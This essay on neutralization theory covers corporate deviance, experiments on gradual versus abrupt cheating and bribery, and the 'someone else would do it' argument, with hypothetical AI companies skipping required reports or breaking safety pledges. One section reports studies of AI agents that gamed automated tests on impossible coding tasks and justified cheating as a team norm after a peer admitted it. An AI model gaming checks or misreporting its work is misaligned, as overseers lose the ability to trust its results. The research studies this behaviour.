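The night before the launch is the hardest part of the story for Vaughan to explain, because some people did see the danger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol argued against launching in such cold weather. NASA officials challenged them, and the company's managers then overruled their own engineers. Vaughan answered that both sides were following the normal rules for such arguments, which required solid data for an objection, and that the engineers' data on temperature were incomplete. The presidential commission that investigated the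 accident judged the managers more harshly, concluding that they had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. If that is right, those managers did have something to excuse, even if the engineers who had accepted the earlier damage did not.

Either account could explain why a government office receives no report from an AI company. The team may have sent the office its written method of counting extended runs and heard no objection for a year. Its engineers would then resemble the shuttle engineers, and they would be surprised to learn they had broken the contract. But if they told new staff not to mention the method outside the team, they knew that the office might object, and Ashforth and Anand's account would fit them better.

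### Receptionists who lied for their clients

Jenkins and Delbridge studied a British company, which they call VoiceTel, where lying was part of the job. VoiceTel answers the telephone for other businesses. It redirects a client's calls to its office, where receptionists let callers believe they have reached the client's office. If the client is unavailable, a receptionist might say that he has just left his desk to make a cup of tea. None of this was illegal, and Jenkins and Delbridge do not treat it as corruption. But most of the staff found lying strange and demanding at first, so they had scruples to overcome.

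The researchers visited over nine months and interviewed 48 receptionists, 15 support staff and three senior managers. The company had grown from four employees in 2000 to 97 in 2007, so it constantly had to teach the practice to new people. It hadn't advertised a job for two years, and it paid employees £250 for recommending a friend or relative. Applicants spent time beside a working receptionist, who then gave an opinion on whether they would fit in.

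The owners did not order anyone to lie. They talked about discretion and excellent service, and left each receptionist to agree with her clients how far she would go. They treated their staff unusually well, with interest-free loans, evenings at the races and, once, £50 notes hidden under the chairs. One receptionist said that because of these benefits she didn't want to let the owners down. This is close to co-optation, although the owners were rewarding good work in general rather than each successful lie.

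The receptionists' main reason for lying was loyalty to the company and its clients, which Sykes and Matza call the appeal to higher loyalties. They also thought the lies did no harm. One said she was more comfortable lying for the clients she knew best, so she seems to have been thinking of particular people more than of customer service as a principle.

The receptionists at VoiceTel still called what they did lying, although Ashforth and Anand would expect years of routine to make people less aware of what they are doing. One laughed as she said how well the company paid her for "sitting on the phone and lying". The receptionists had stopped treating it as a problem, and many enjoyed being good at it. They accepted the practice while still recognizing what it was, which differs from what Vaughan found at NASA.

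The case is better evidence of how a company keeps deceiving people than of how an honest company comes to deceive them, because VoiceTel had planned to deceive callers from the start. Jenkins and Delbridge had not set out to study lying, but they added questions about it when it came up in interviews, and 30 of the 48 receptionists discussed it. Some of the other 18 may not have been asked, or they may have found lying too ordinary to mention. A lie about a cup of tea does the caller very little harm, and it would presumably take more to make people comfortable with hiding a safety problem.

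### Do people slide into wrongdoing or jump?

Of the three routes, small steps are the easiest to study in a laboratory. Offenders often say they began with small violations. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* recounts that Bernard Madoff, who stole billions of dollars from investors, told a magazine that it starts with "taking a little bit" and then "snowballs into something big". But Madoff, like Cressey's prisoners, gave his account after he had been caught.

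*The slippery slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) reports four experiments that tested the idea. In one, 73 students solved maths problems in three rounds, marked their own work and paid themselves from an envelope. Hidden codes on the papers let the researchers check who had taken too much. One group could earn $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another earned nothing in the first two rounds and $2.50 an answer in the third. For the last group, the payment rose from $0.25 to $1.00 and then to $2.50, and this group cheated at double the rate of the others. Practice alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the students who could earn $2.50 throughout had as many rounds to get used to cheating and more to gain from it early on.

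In another experiment, 92 people repeatedly judged which side of a box contained more dots, and one answer paid better than the other whether or not it was correct. Over 50 rounds, half of them got more and more chances to cheat, while the others got chances only in the last five rounds. In *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, Reeck and Ariely (2025) later reanalysed the data and found that 26.1% of the first group had cheated at every opportunity in those last five rounds, compared with 6.5% of the second. The difference is large but rests on few people, about twelve in the first group and three in the second.

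Welsh and colleagues also interrupted the task just before the last five rounds and asked participants whether they agreed with certain excuses. One was that people shouldn't be held accountable for wrong answers when the dots disappear so quickly. The gradual group accepted such excuses more readily, and people who accepted them cheated more. This is weaker support for Bandura than it seems because, as Reeck and Ariely note, everyone they classed as a continuous cheater had already settled into giving the better-paid answer before the interruption. Those participants may have found the excuses convincing because they had already cheated.

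Reeck and Ariely also reanalysed an experiment in which 89 participants played a rigged slot machine before each of four rounds of the dots task. One group always won $2.50 and the other always lost $2.50. Among the losers, the share who were cheating continuously by the end of the round rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth. Among the winners, it rose only from 19% to 26%, or from eight people to eleven. So most of the increase in cheating over the four rounds was among people who might have felt they were owed something.

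In their own experiments, Reeck and Ariely found that people who cheated continuously did so faster but, like the receptionists, still knew what they were doing. In a pilot with 36 students, participants who switched to continuous cheating went from spending about two thirds of a second on a tempting question to about 0.4 seconds, which suggests that they had stopped weighing each answer. But in a later experiment with 79 people, the continuous cheaters rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the other participants rated theirs. When the researchers described such cheating to them, both groups judged it equally inappropriate.

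In *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found the opposite pattern for a more serious offence. In their first study, 86 students each played the head of a construction company. In each of five rounds, the student and a competitor had $50,000 apiece to bid for a contract worth $120,000. The higher bid won, and equal bids split the contract. Students could also bribe the official who awarded it. In the abrupt version, they could invite him on a private holiday, after which he gave them the whole contract whenever the bids were equal. In the gradual version, they could first invite him to a banquet, which gave them a smaller advantage, and then offer the holiday. Both routes cost the same in total.

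More students gave the severe bribe when they could do it at once. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports that the odds of giving it (the number of students who did divided by the number who did not) were 4.82 times higher than in the gradual version. If one student in five had given the severe bribe in the gradual version, for example, a little over half would have given it in the abrupt one. Three more studies found the same pattern, including one with real money and another in which participants played all the roles. The Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* reports that participants in all four studies rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery, so a belief that the severe bribe was fine does not explain why they gave it.

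Köbis and colleagues suggest that one serious act may be easier to justify than two acts in a row, since each act threatens people's good opinion of themselves. *Leaping into Corruption*, a Scientific American article that two of them co-wrote, adds that a person can call a single bribe a "one time thing". It also mentions another possible explanation, that people who get a sudden opportunity feel they are finally receiving what they deserve. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

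These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers meant different things by "gradual". In Welsh's experiments, the temptation grew without any action by the participants, and everyone reached the last round. Each lie was also small and easy to pass off as a mistake. Köbis's participants had to choose bribery twice to take the gradual route, and they could not pass off inviting an official to a banquet as a mistake. Someone who was willing to bribe once but not twice would give the severe bribe only in the abrupt version. Köbis said that people might be reluctant to repeat a corrupt act "especially when the decisions appear in rapid succession". People therefore seem more likely to move gradually into serious violations when each step is ambiguous and they have time to get used to it, though neither team tested that directly.

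A researcher writing in The Conversation objected that students in a bribery game have never worked under the pressures real officials face. He had interviewed people convicted of taking bribes, including a politician whom the bribe payer had groomed for months. The same criticism applies to the experiments that found a slide from small violations to larger ones. None of them included older colleagues who explained how things are done or a procedure participants had inherited, so they test only the part of Ashforth and Anand's model about small steps.

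If Köbis is right, a good record may be poor protection against a single large violation. An AI team might report every run for three years and then leave out the biggest one, because reporting it would delay the most important release in the company's history. The team could do this without a routine of breaking the contract or newcomers to persuade, as long as its members believed that this case was exceptional and would not happen again.

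## The view that the excuse follows the act, and the evidence on which comes first

Many criminologists doubt that people need an excuse before they first break a rule. They think people more often break the rule, feel uneasy or face a question about it, and only then find an excuse. The excuse can still matter, because the person has it ready for the next time. But if these criminologists are right, taking an excuse away from people who have always kept a rule would do little to stop them from breaking it.

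### The case for putting the act first

Sykes and Matza thought that delinquents had their excuses before they first committed a particular kind of crime. Dickinson and Jacques (2019) report in *Drug Sellers' Neutralizations of Guiltless Drug Sales* that researchers have found little support for this, and mention one study by Robert Agnew as an exception. The alternative view is that an offender probably finds the excuse after his first offence and uses it to quiet his guilt before later ones. Dickinson and Jacques trace this view to Travis Hirschi in 1969 and to later work by W. William Minor and by Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes. Minor called neutralization a "hardening process" in the title of a 1984 article.

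Both sides expect a man who has embezzled ten times to have had an excuse in mind before the tenth, but they disagree about whether he had one before the first. Cressey's interviews with convicted prisoners can't settle that. The order matters in practice because a company has to deal with the excuse before anyone breaks the rule if the excuse comes first. If it comes afterwards, the best time to act may be just after the first violation, before the person has settled on an explanation he can use again.

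Maruna and Copes went further in a 2005 review of five decades of research. They thought the results were so mixed partly because criminologists had treated neutralization as an explanation of why people start offending. They asked how anyone could neutralize something he had not done yet, and proposed that excuses help to explain why some offenders carry on and others stop.

People can foresee that they will feel guilty and prepare an excuse before they act, as someone might before missing a party. The question Maruna and Copes raise is therefore less damaging to Sykes and Matza than it sounds. Maruna and Copes make a stronger objection when they complain that the original theory is hard to test. To show that an excuse started someone offending, a researcher has to ask him about the excuse before his first offence, then wait to see whether he offends.

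They also rejected the idea that every excuse is bad and that an offender reforms only by accepting complete responsibility. A man who says he stole because he was drinking is denying some of his responsibility, but he may also mean that stealing isn't like him, and believing that might make it easier for him to stop. The same excuse could help another man keep stealing if he expects to keep drinking.

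Ljubicic reports that Agnew himself counted the problem of timing among the basic objections to the theory. A handbook chapter, *Neutralization* (2021), still lists whether neutralizations come before deviant behaviour as an unsettled issue, although it also concludes that they play an important role in the decision to offend. Those two statements are compatible only if the decision to offend can be a decision to offend again.

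### Street offenders who excuse decent conduct

A different objection concerns what excuses are for. Sykes and Matza assumed that offenders feel guilty about their crimes. In 2005 Volkan Topalli published interviews with active drug dealers, street robbers and carjackers in St. Louis, many of whom seemed instead to need excuses for behaving well. They cared about living up to what criminologists call the code of the streets, under which a man who lets a victim off looks weak, so they had to explain mercy and other conventionally good behavior to themselves and their friends.

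Other researchers have questioned how general this is. *Neutralization Without Drift* describes carjackers who did excuse their bad conduct, saying that it was "not 'really them'", but remained committed criminals. They made excuses without what Matza called "drift", a temporary release from moral restraint that lets people move in and out of crime. The two sets of interviews may have caught different sides of the same kind of person, who wants to seem tough to his friends but decent to an academic interviewer.

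Dickinson and Jacques found a similar mixture among 63 people who had recently sold illegal drugs in and around St. Louis and Atlanta. Sellers of marijuana, LSD and mushrooms rarely expressed guilt. One said, "I don't believe what I am doing is wrong." In the St. Louis group, people who sold heroin, crack or methamphetamine felt guilty about what the drugs could do to their customers. But even sellers who reported no guilt used excuses, apparently to avoid thinking of themselves as drug dealers.

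An excuse is therefore poor evidence that the speaker felt guilty, and it can be poor evidence that he did anything wrong. In an AI company where everyone admires speed, an engineer who files the report on time, as the contract requires, might excuse herself to her teammates by saying that the lawyers insisted. Dickinson and Jacques point out that people may also offer an excuse because a researcher has asked them directly about guilt, or because they want to make a good impression.

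Topalli's findings don't refute Sykes and Matza, who were writing about young people with some attachment to conventional society. Most employees are more like those young people than like Topalli's offenders. But an employee can belong to a profession, a team and a country at once, and it is not obvious in advance whose disapproval he most wants to avoid.

### The view that people act on gains and risks

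An economist might explain rule-breaking without guilt. On this view, a person weighs what he would gain by breaking the rule against the chance of getting caught and what he would then lose. If the gain looks larger, he breaks the rule, and he thinks about how to explain it when somebody demands an explanation.

Enron's auditors are easy to describe in this way. *High-Risk Deviant Decisions* (Trinkle, Warkentin and colleagues, 2021) reports that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, received $52 million in fees from the company, more than half of it for consulting. Enron could take that business elsewhere if it disliked the audit, so the auditors had a strong reason to overlook false figures whether or not they had found an excuse for doing so. TIME offered the same kind of explanation for the electrical price-fixers, that they had feared getting caught rather than doing wrong.

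The economic view is hard to distinguish from its rival if guilt is one of the things people weigh before breaking a rule. An excuse then makes the violation easier by reducing guilt, and Sykes and Matza could agree with that. Their view conflicts with a narrower version in which only money, career and punishment count. That version implies that if two employees face the same gain and the same risk, the one who accepts more excuses should be no more likely to break the rule.

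### Studies that question the same people repeatedly

Agnew's 1994 study used the National Youth Survey, which followed a sample of young Americans who were between 11 and 17 when it began. Interviewers questioned 1,725 of them in early 1977. Agnew used the next two rounds, a year apart, which had 1,655 and 1,626 respondents. He compared their answers to four questions about violence, most of which were versions of denial of the victim, with the violence they reported.

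Few of the young people approved of violence in general or were indifferent to it, but many thought it acceptable in particular situations. Those who accepted such justifications were more violent, and this held over time as well as within a single round. Acceptance was most likely to lead to violence among those who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends.

That last finding is the strongest evidence for Agnew's view. If the survey had only picked out teenagers who liked fighting, we would not expect the justifications to matter most among those who disapproved of it. Sykes and Matza would predict this pattern, because only a person who accepts a rule needs a justification for breaking it. The part about friends also fits their account, since a boy's friends may supply both the justification and the occasion to use it.

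The study still can't show that anyone had the excuse before his first act of violence. Some respondents were in their late teens, and a boy who had fought at 13 could have adopted the excuse then, stated it in one interview and fought again before the next. Researchers can control statistically for earlier violence, but only if respondents remember and report it. It is also unclear what the answers mean. Someone who thinks that people who start fights deserve to be hit may be excusing himself from a rule, or he may just have a more permissive rule than his teachers.

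Later researchers who followed teenagers over several years have disagreed about whether neutralizing mostly leads to delinquency or follows from it. Topalli, Higgins and Copes (2014), in *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency*, used data from an evaluation of an American anti-gang programme. They sorted the young people into four groups by how readily they neutralized and how much delinquency they reported. The groups' ranking barely changed between the ages of 12 and 16. Those who neutralized most were also the most delinquent throughout, and the statistical model indicated that neutralizing affected delinquency.

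Lines that stay parallel for years are hard for either view to explain. If excuses led people to offend, some teenagers should take up an excuse and then get worse. If offending led to the excuses, delinquency should rise first. Topalli and colleagues suggested that readiness to make excuses may be a lasting difference between individuals, like being short-tempered, and that practitioners should try to identify the people most prone to it. If so, asking whether the excuse or the act came first on a particular occasion may be the wrong question for many offenders.

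*Rationalizing Delinquency*, which used repeated surveys of 626 young people in the New Hampshire Youth Study, gives the sceptics more support. In its statistical models, attitudes and behaviour had some influence on each other, but behaviour affected attitudes much more than the reverse. "Attitudes" is broader than neutralizations, since it can include plain approval, so the result doesn't directly contradict Topalli's. But it is what one would expect if people tend to adjust their opinions to what they have already done.

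A loop would explain most of these findings. A person breaks a rule, finds or borrows a reason that makes it bearable, and is then a little more likely to break it again. Fida, Paciello and colleagues (2023) describe something like this in *Withstanding moral disengagement*. They studied counterproductive work behaviour, which is conduct that harms an employer or colleagues, and treated moral disengagement as a key link in how it becomes routine. The link was weaker among employees who were confident that they could regulate their own moral conduct. Among the most confident, earlier misconduct did not lead to later misconduct through moral disengagement.

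None of this does much to explain how the loop starts. A person may first break a rule because of an excuse picked up from others, or out of haste. Researchers who begin with 12-year-olds, or with employees who have been at a firm for years, mostly start too late to observe that first violation.

### Asking employees what they would do

Researchers who study workplaces often give people a vignette, which describes an imaginary violation, and ask whether they would do the same. Vignettes let researchers ask about acts that few employees would admit to, and ensure that everyone responds to the same situation. Nicole Piquero, Stephen Tibbetts and Michael Blankenship used this method in 2005 to apply neutralization to corporate crime. The best-known study of ordinary employees concerns computer security.

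*Neutralization* (Siponen and Vance, 2010) contains three stories about managers. In one, Pekka needs to analyse a customer database while travelling. The database includes credit card numbers, and his company forbids employees to copy such data to unencrypted USB drives. Pekka copies it to one anyway, expecting to save the company a lot of time and money, although he knows that a colleague was recently reprimanded for doing this. The other stories are about a workstation left logged in and a shared password.

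Respondents estimated how likely they would be to do what the character did. In the same questionnaire, they said how much they agreed with statements expressing six excuses, how likely and how serious punishment would be, and how ashamed they would feel. A correlation measures how closely two sets of answers go together, from 0 for no consistent pattern to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. A minus sign means that one goes down as the other goes up.

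| What the questions measured | One of the statements, shortened | Correlation with intention to violate |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | It is all right if you get your work done | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | It is all right under a tight deadline | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | My hard work compensates for an occasional violation | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | It is OK if no one gets hurt | 0.53 |
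| Condemnation of the condemners | It is less wrong if the policy is too restrictive | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | It is OK if you aren't sure what the policy is | 0.34 |
| Informal sanctions | I would lose the respect of my co-workers | −0.30 |
| Formal sanctions | I would be formally reprimanded | −0.28 |
| Shame | I would be ashamed if others knew | −0.26 |

These correlations are large for research of this kind, and they appear to count against the narrow economic view. By the usual calculation, which squares the correlation, answers about getting the work done account for about 44% of the variation in intention, and answers about formal punishment account for about 8%.

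However, the comparison favors the excuses. Agreeing that "It is all right to violate the policy if you get your work done" is very close to saying that one would do it, and someone who had already decided to copy the database could hardly disagree. A question about the chance of a reprimand, by contrast, is about the company. The stories also contain reasons for breaking the rules. Pekka is trying to save his employer money, so it is not surprising that the excuse about getting work done had the strongest connection with intention. The six sets of answers also overlapped a good deal, with correlations from 0.50 to 0.77, which makes it hard to tell which excuse accounted for the connection with intention.

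People who answer everything on one questionnaire may give similar answers for reasons unrelated to the subject. To address this, Siponen and Vance put the items in random order and ran several statistical checks, none of which pointed to a serious problem. These steps can't establish whether the excuses or the intentions came first, because respondents gave both at the same sitting.

Asking respondents what they intend to do doesn't show that the excuse comes before the act, because their excuses could have come from earlier violations. Siponen and Vance had asked security specialists at Finnish organizations which breaches were most common, and 24 of the 54 who replied mentioned failing to lock or log out of a workstation. Using common breaches made the stories realistic, but it also means that many of the respondents who read them had probably left a workstation unlocked that month.

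Trinkle and colleagues applied the method to a violation with a much heavier penalty. They asked future auditors about altering an auditor's working papers to hide a security problem at a client. An auditor who did this could lose his licence and his career. The threat of punishment made respondents less willing to do it, but they could still lean towards it by denying responsibility, for example by saying that a supervisor had pressured them. That excuse was the weakest in the earlier study. It may matter more here because a junior auditor has a supervisor who can make his life difficult.

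The vignettes are evidence against the view that gains and punishments alone explain rule-breaking, but they provide little evidence on whether the excuse or the inclination came first. They may also exaggerate how often people think of excuses on their own, because a questionnaire gives them ready-made excuses to agree with. Tiina Vestman, in a 2020 dissertation at the University of Jyväskylä, concluded that employees do not necessarily use neutralization techniques to justify their security breaches. For example, an employee who leaves his screen unlocked when he goes for coffee may have no opinion about it.

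### Guilt before misconduct and guilt after it

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences* (Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) combined the results of many studies of moral disengagement at work. Employees who disengaged more also committed more misconduct. Moral disengagement still helped to predict outcomes after the researchers accounted for narcissism, psychopathy and similar traits, so unpleasant personalities do not fully explain the connection. Disengagement was higher among employees who had abusive bosses or faced office politics, and lower among those who had ethical leaders or were treated fairly, though the connections with ethical leadership and fair treatment were weaker.

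The results on guilt partly support Bandura's claim that moral disengagement works before the act, by reducing the guilt people expect to feel. People who disengaged more expected less guilt, noticed moral issues less and judged wrongdoing less severely, and these differences statistically accounted for part of their greater misconduct. Yet they reported more guilt and shame after misconduct.

This could mean that excuses wear off. An engineer might persuade herself on Thursday that nobody will miss the report, then doubt it by Sunday. Sykes and Matza had said that the techniques often protect people only partly. Sceptics can also explain the finding, because if people feel guilty first and then look for excuses, those with the most guilt will have the most excuses. A third possibility is that people who do more wrong have more to feel guilty about. In *Do moral disengagers experience guilt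 following workplace misconduct?*, Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took up the same distinction between the guilt people expect and the guilt they feel later, which much of the older debate ignored.

The meta-analysis can't by itself establish which of these explanations is right. Combining many studies gives a more reliable estimate of how strongly disengagement and misconduct are associated, but if each study measured both at a single moment, adding more of them doesn't help show which came first. The statistical test of guilt as a step between the two has a similar limit. The researchers have to put disengagement before misconduct when they set up the model, and a good fit doesn't rule out the reverse order.

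### What random assignment adds

To find out whether an excuse leads to violations, researchers should run an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the excuse and who doesn't. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything else, including their past offences and how much they wanted to break the rule.

It is hard to test in people whether the excuse or the act comes first, especially if the excuse is supposed to come from friends or colleagues, because people choose their friends. A boy who wants to steal may look for friends who steal, and they will tend to share his excuses without having taught him any. Criminologists have used surveys and data on friendship networks to separate the effect of choosing similar friends from the effect of being influenced by them, and both seem to be real. Experiments are difficult because it is hard to assign someone a friend, and harder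 to arrange real rule-breaking in a laboratory.

Murat Ozer, a criminologist at the University of Cincinnati, and his colleagues tested AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to carry out a task by themselves. In both studies described here, agents received short programming tasks whose automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. They were told that a task would count as finished only if every test passed, so they could not succeed honestly. They could either report the contradiction or cheat.

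Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, first asked seven models what they would do in written dilemmas. Answering as themselves, the models chose a dishonest or harmful shortcut once in 700 answers. When told to assume human impulses such as stress and fear, they chose it 64 times in 700. Excuses appeared almost entirely in the answers that took the shortcut. Among the three models that took one, the shortcut answers contained 3.23 neutralization techniques on average, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. Denial of responsibility appeared in 98% of the shortcut answers and necessity in 94%.

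The pattern is striking, but it has the same weakness as the questionnaires. Each model gave its choice and its reasons in one answer, and asking for a decision with an explanation will produce an explanation that matches the decision.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen the shortcut in none of its 200 dilemmas, but it cheated in 103 of 120 tasks. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had also refused every shortcut in the dilemmas, and they never cheated in 240 tasks. Across the five models in the main test, what a model said it would do was only weakly related to what it did. People may predict their own conduct better than language models do, but the result is still a reason to be careful with research on employees that measures only their stated intentions.

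In an additional, unplanned run, Ozer and Nti told the agents which of the conflicting instructions took priority and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts. This clarification removed an excuse, because the agents could no longer claim that the instructions left them no choice. But it also gave them an honest way to finish, so the result can't show that the excuse had caused the cheating.

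### A teammate who says that everyone does it

The second study, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026), tested whether an excuse can spread. It used 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model. The agents had separate tasks and could read a shared chat. A fourth teammate followed a script. In some teams it announced that it had cheated on the same kind of problem and that everyone did so. In others it announced that it had reported the problem honestly, and in the rest it said nothing. The researchers fixed their predictions and analysis before collecting data.

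| What the fourth teammate said | Agents that cheated | Cheating agents that called it normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.9% | 3.4% |
| It had cheated, and everyone did | 66.2% | 13.7% |
| It had reported the problem honestly | 55.7% | Not compared |

The message admitting to cheating quadrupled the share of cheaters who called their conduct normal, but it raised cheating by only about three percentage points. The honest message had a larger effect on conduct. Ozer and colleagues suggest that agents learned from it that their team would accept an honest report.

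The average is small, but the models differed widely. The Claude models never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever the teammate said. Among agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, cheating rose from 78.3% with a silent teammate to 98.3% after the admission, and fell to 45.0% after the honest message. Timing explains some of these differences, because the teammate spoke only after every agent had run its tests once. By then most of the GPT agents had already cheated, but the DeepSeek agents were still undecided because they usually tried an honest solution first.

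Agents that cheated wrote about "the team norm" or "the team's established practice" and rarely repeated the claim that everyone does it. Their only evidence of a norm was one remark by a stranger. They resemble the newcomer in Ashforth and Anand's account, who takes her colleagues' excuse for the normal reading of the rule, but they needed much less persuading.

The experiment partly supports both sides of the dispute about timing. Some of the additional cheaters had heard the justification before they cheated, and because assignment was random, they could not have sought out a teammate who would supply it. But the teams that heard the admission had only 14 more cheaters than the silent teams (278 compared with 264), while they made 29 more claims that cheating was normal (38 compared with 9). Even if all 14 extra cheaters made such a claim, about half of the additional claims would have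 come from agents that would probably have cheated anyway. For those agents, the excuse changed how they explained their cheating but not whether they cheated, as the sceptics would expect.

The message also combined an admission of cheating, an explanation of how the teammate did it and a claim that this was common. An agent might have copied the behaviour and picked up the justification without needing it in order to cheat. Ozer and colleagues argue that their results support the theory that people learn both conduct and justifications from others, and the results do show that the two can spread together. Testing whether the justification affected the conduct would require another group of teams in which the teammate admits cheating but gives no justification.

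The count of excuses is also less exact than the count of cheating. Software could check whether an agent had cheated, but two other AI models had to judge whether the agent had called cheating normal, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. The two models agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. A human coder who did not know which message the agents had seen found a somewhat clearer difference, with 7 such claims in a sample of 56 cheaters after the admission and none in a sample of 52 from the silent teams. The effect is therefore probably not a product of how the AI models judged the claims.

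The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. They expected this to discourage agents from breaking the instruction not to discuss their tasks. Instead, the share that did so rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of these messages reported the faulty test, so the agents may have treated the auditor as someone they could report it to.

None of this shows how employees behave. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of excuses, so a model can produce the right excuse at the right point without feeling the guilt that, in neutralization theory, the excuse is supposed to relieve. Ozer and Nti say they do not claim that the models feel temptation or stress. A model's written reasoning also may not show what caused its behaviour, so an excuse that appears before the cheating in a transcript did not necessarily help cause it.

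The results also depend heavily on which models the researchers included. With two more models like Claude, the average rate of cheating would have been much lower, and a newer version of any of the models might behave differently. Employees, unlike agents, will see their colleagues again and have careers to lose. Ozer and colleagues reply that this simplicity is useful, because a message that changes conduct without friendship or a shared history must be working through its content. That is a fair argument about how influence can work, but researchers will have to test on people whether the same message would lead them to break a rule they would otherwise have kept.

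## "Someone else would do it anyway" as an argument and as an excuse

People who use the replacement argument predict that the harm will happen even if they refuse, and they may be right. If a salesman turns down a dishonest order, a colleague may accept it. It therefore helps to know when the argument is sound before examining how people use it as an excuse.

### George and the weapons laboratory

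The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man isn't keen on such weapons either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the post will go to another chemist who has no scruples about the work and would probably pursue it with more enthusiasm.

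Utilitarians, who judge acts only by their results, should find it easy to conclude that George ought to take the job. His family would have an income, the research would go more slowly, and it is hard to name anyone his refusal would help. Williams replied that many people would doubt whether taking the job could be the right answer at all.

Politicians have used the same reasoning to defend arms sales. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) cites a British debate from October 2016, after allegations that weapons exported to Saudi Arabia had contributed to war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, told members of parliament who wanted to suspend the sales that other Western countries would quickly replace Britain as a supplier and would have "nothing like the same compunctions".

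A seller who says this has to explain what his scruples achieve. They help no one in Yemen unless they stop a sale or change its terms. But if they stop a sale, by his own reasoning a less scrupulous country will fill the order. So the advantage must come from the conditions he attaches to his sales, and his critics can ask what those are. George can defend himself more easily, because he could slow the research just by doing it without enthusiasm.

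### How much harm a refusal prevents

Suppose the AI company from the earlier examples and a competitor have signed a pledge that neither will release a model that can break into hospital computers until the hospitals have fixed a certain weakness. The company's team wants to release its model now. Suppose also that the first release would cause 100 units of harm and a second would add none, because criminals need only one such model. The team believes there is a 90% chance that the competitor will release one whatever the team does.

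If the company breaks the pledge, the harm is 100. If it keeps the pledge, the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is 0.9 × 100 = 90, which is 10 lower. The team has a fair point, but that reduction still matters, because if the 100 units were deaths, keeping the pledge would save ten lives on average.

The result changes a great deal if one alters the facts slightly.

| Situation | Expected harm if the company breaks the pledge | Expected harm if it keeps the pledge | What keeping it saves |
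|---|---|---|---|
| One shared harm; the competitor has a 0.9 chance of breaching either way | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Each breach adds its own harm of 100; the chance is 0.9 either way | 190 | 90 | 100 |
| One shared harm; the chance is 0.2 if the company keeps the pledge and 0.9 if it doesn't | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Each breach adds its own harm, and the chance rises from 0.2 to 0.9 | 190 | 20 | 170 |
| One shared harm; the chance is 0.9, but the competitor's breach would come later and do half the harm | 100 | 45 | 55 |
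| One shared harm; the chance is 0.9, but the competitor's breach would do 20% more harm | 100 | 108 | −8 |

The second row would apply if, for example, each model leaked the medical records of its own company's users. A leak by the competitor would not protect the company's own users, so keeping the pledge saves the full 100 whatever the competitor does. A team that still cites the competitor is using a different excuse, that everybody does it.

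In the third row, the competitor would probably keep the pledge if the company kept it, but would break it too if the company did. This case is easy to misjudge because the team could take the competitor's later release of its own model as proof that the breach made no difference, when that release was a reaction to the breach.

Only the last row supports George's colleague. Even in that row, keeping the pledge makes things worse only if the competitor's breach would do over 11% more harm than the company's, because there is a 10% chance that the competitor would not breach.

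So a person who uses the argument needs to know how certain it is that someone else would act, whether that person would do as much harm just as soon, and whether the other person's act depends on his own. George's colleague could name the other candidate, which is much better evidence than a general belief that "someone" would take the job. Timing is easy to overlook, but a competitor who would release the same model next year isn't a full replacement if hospitals can repair their computers in the meantime.

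The argument can also hold for one company and not for another in the same industry. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman compare two American companies that sold opioid painkillers. A spokeswoman for McKesson, for years the largest distributor, said that anyone who thought it influenced the volume of opioids prescribed or consumed misunderstood its role. Purdue Pharma could hardly say the same, because its marketing of OxyContin increased sales and the resulting overdose deaths. A distributor that only delivers what doctors have already prescribed may be replaceable, but a company that creates demand causes harm that might not have happened otherwise.

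These questions help distinguish a sound use of the argument from an excuse, since someone who means it as an argument should change their mind when the answers change. If the team learns that the competitor has postponed its model by a year, the team should become less willing to break the pledge. If it immediately finds another competitor to worry about, its prediction about the first competitor probably wasn't its real reason. Bandura warned that people who already want to act tend to estimate the threat from an opponent in a way that suits them, and his warning applies here too.

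### When every competitor believes it

A belief that others will break a rule can become true because everyone holds it. Suppose the company and its competitor both care about the hospitals, but each values the profit from an early release as much as preventing 30 units of harm. Each therefore keeps the pledge only if it expects doing so to prevent more than 30 units. If both think there is a 90% chance that the other will breach, keeping the pledge prevents only 10 expected units, so both break it. If both put the chance at 20%, keeping the pledge prevents 80, so both keep it. The decision changes at 70%, where keeping the pledge prevents exactly 30.

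The companies have the same values and the same opportunity for profit in both cases, and only their expectations of each other change. After both have broken the pledge, each can truthfully say that the other was going to break it. But the breaches were avoidable, because both companies would have kept the pledge if each had expected the other to. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as a "self-fulfilling cycle", in which people who care about the harm act selfishly because they expect selfishness from people who are reasoning in the same way.

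Falk and colleagues give bribery as an example. A citizen who wants an illegitimate permit can try several officials and needs only one to accept. Officials take bribes in secret, so an honest official cannot credibly show his colleagues that he is honest. If he is sure that one of them is corrupt, he may conclude that refusing the bribe only gives the money to someone else. Many officials can end up taking bribes this way even though few wanted a corrupt office.

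### If refusing really prevents nothing

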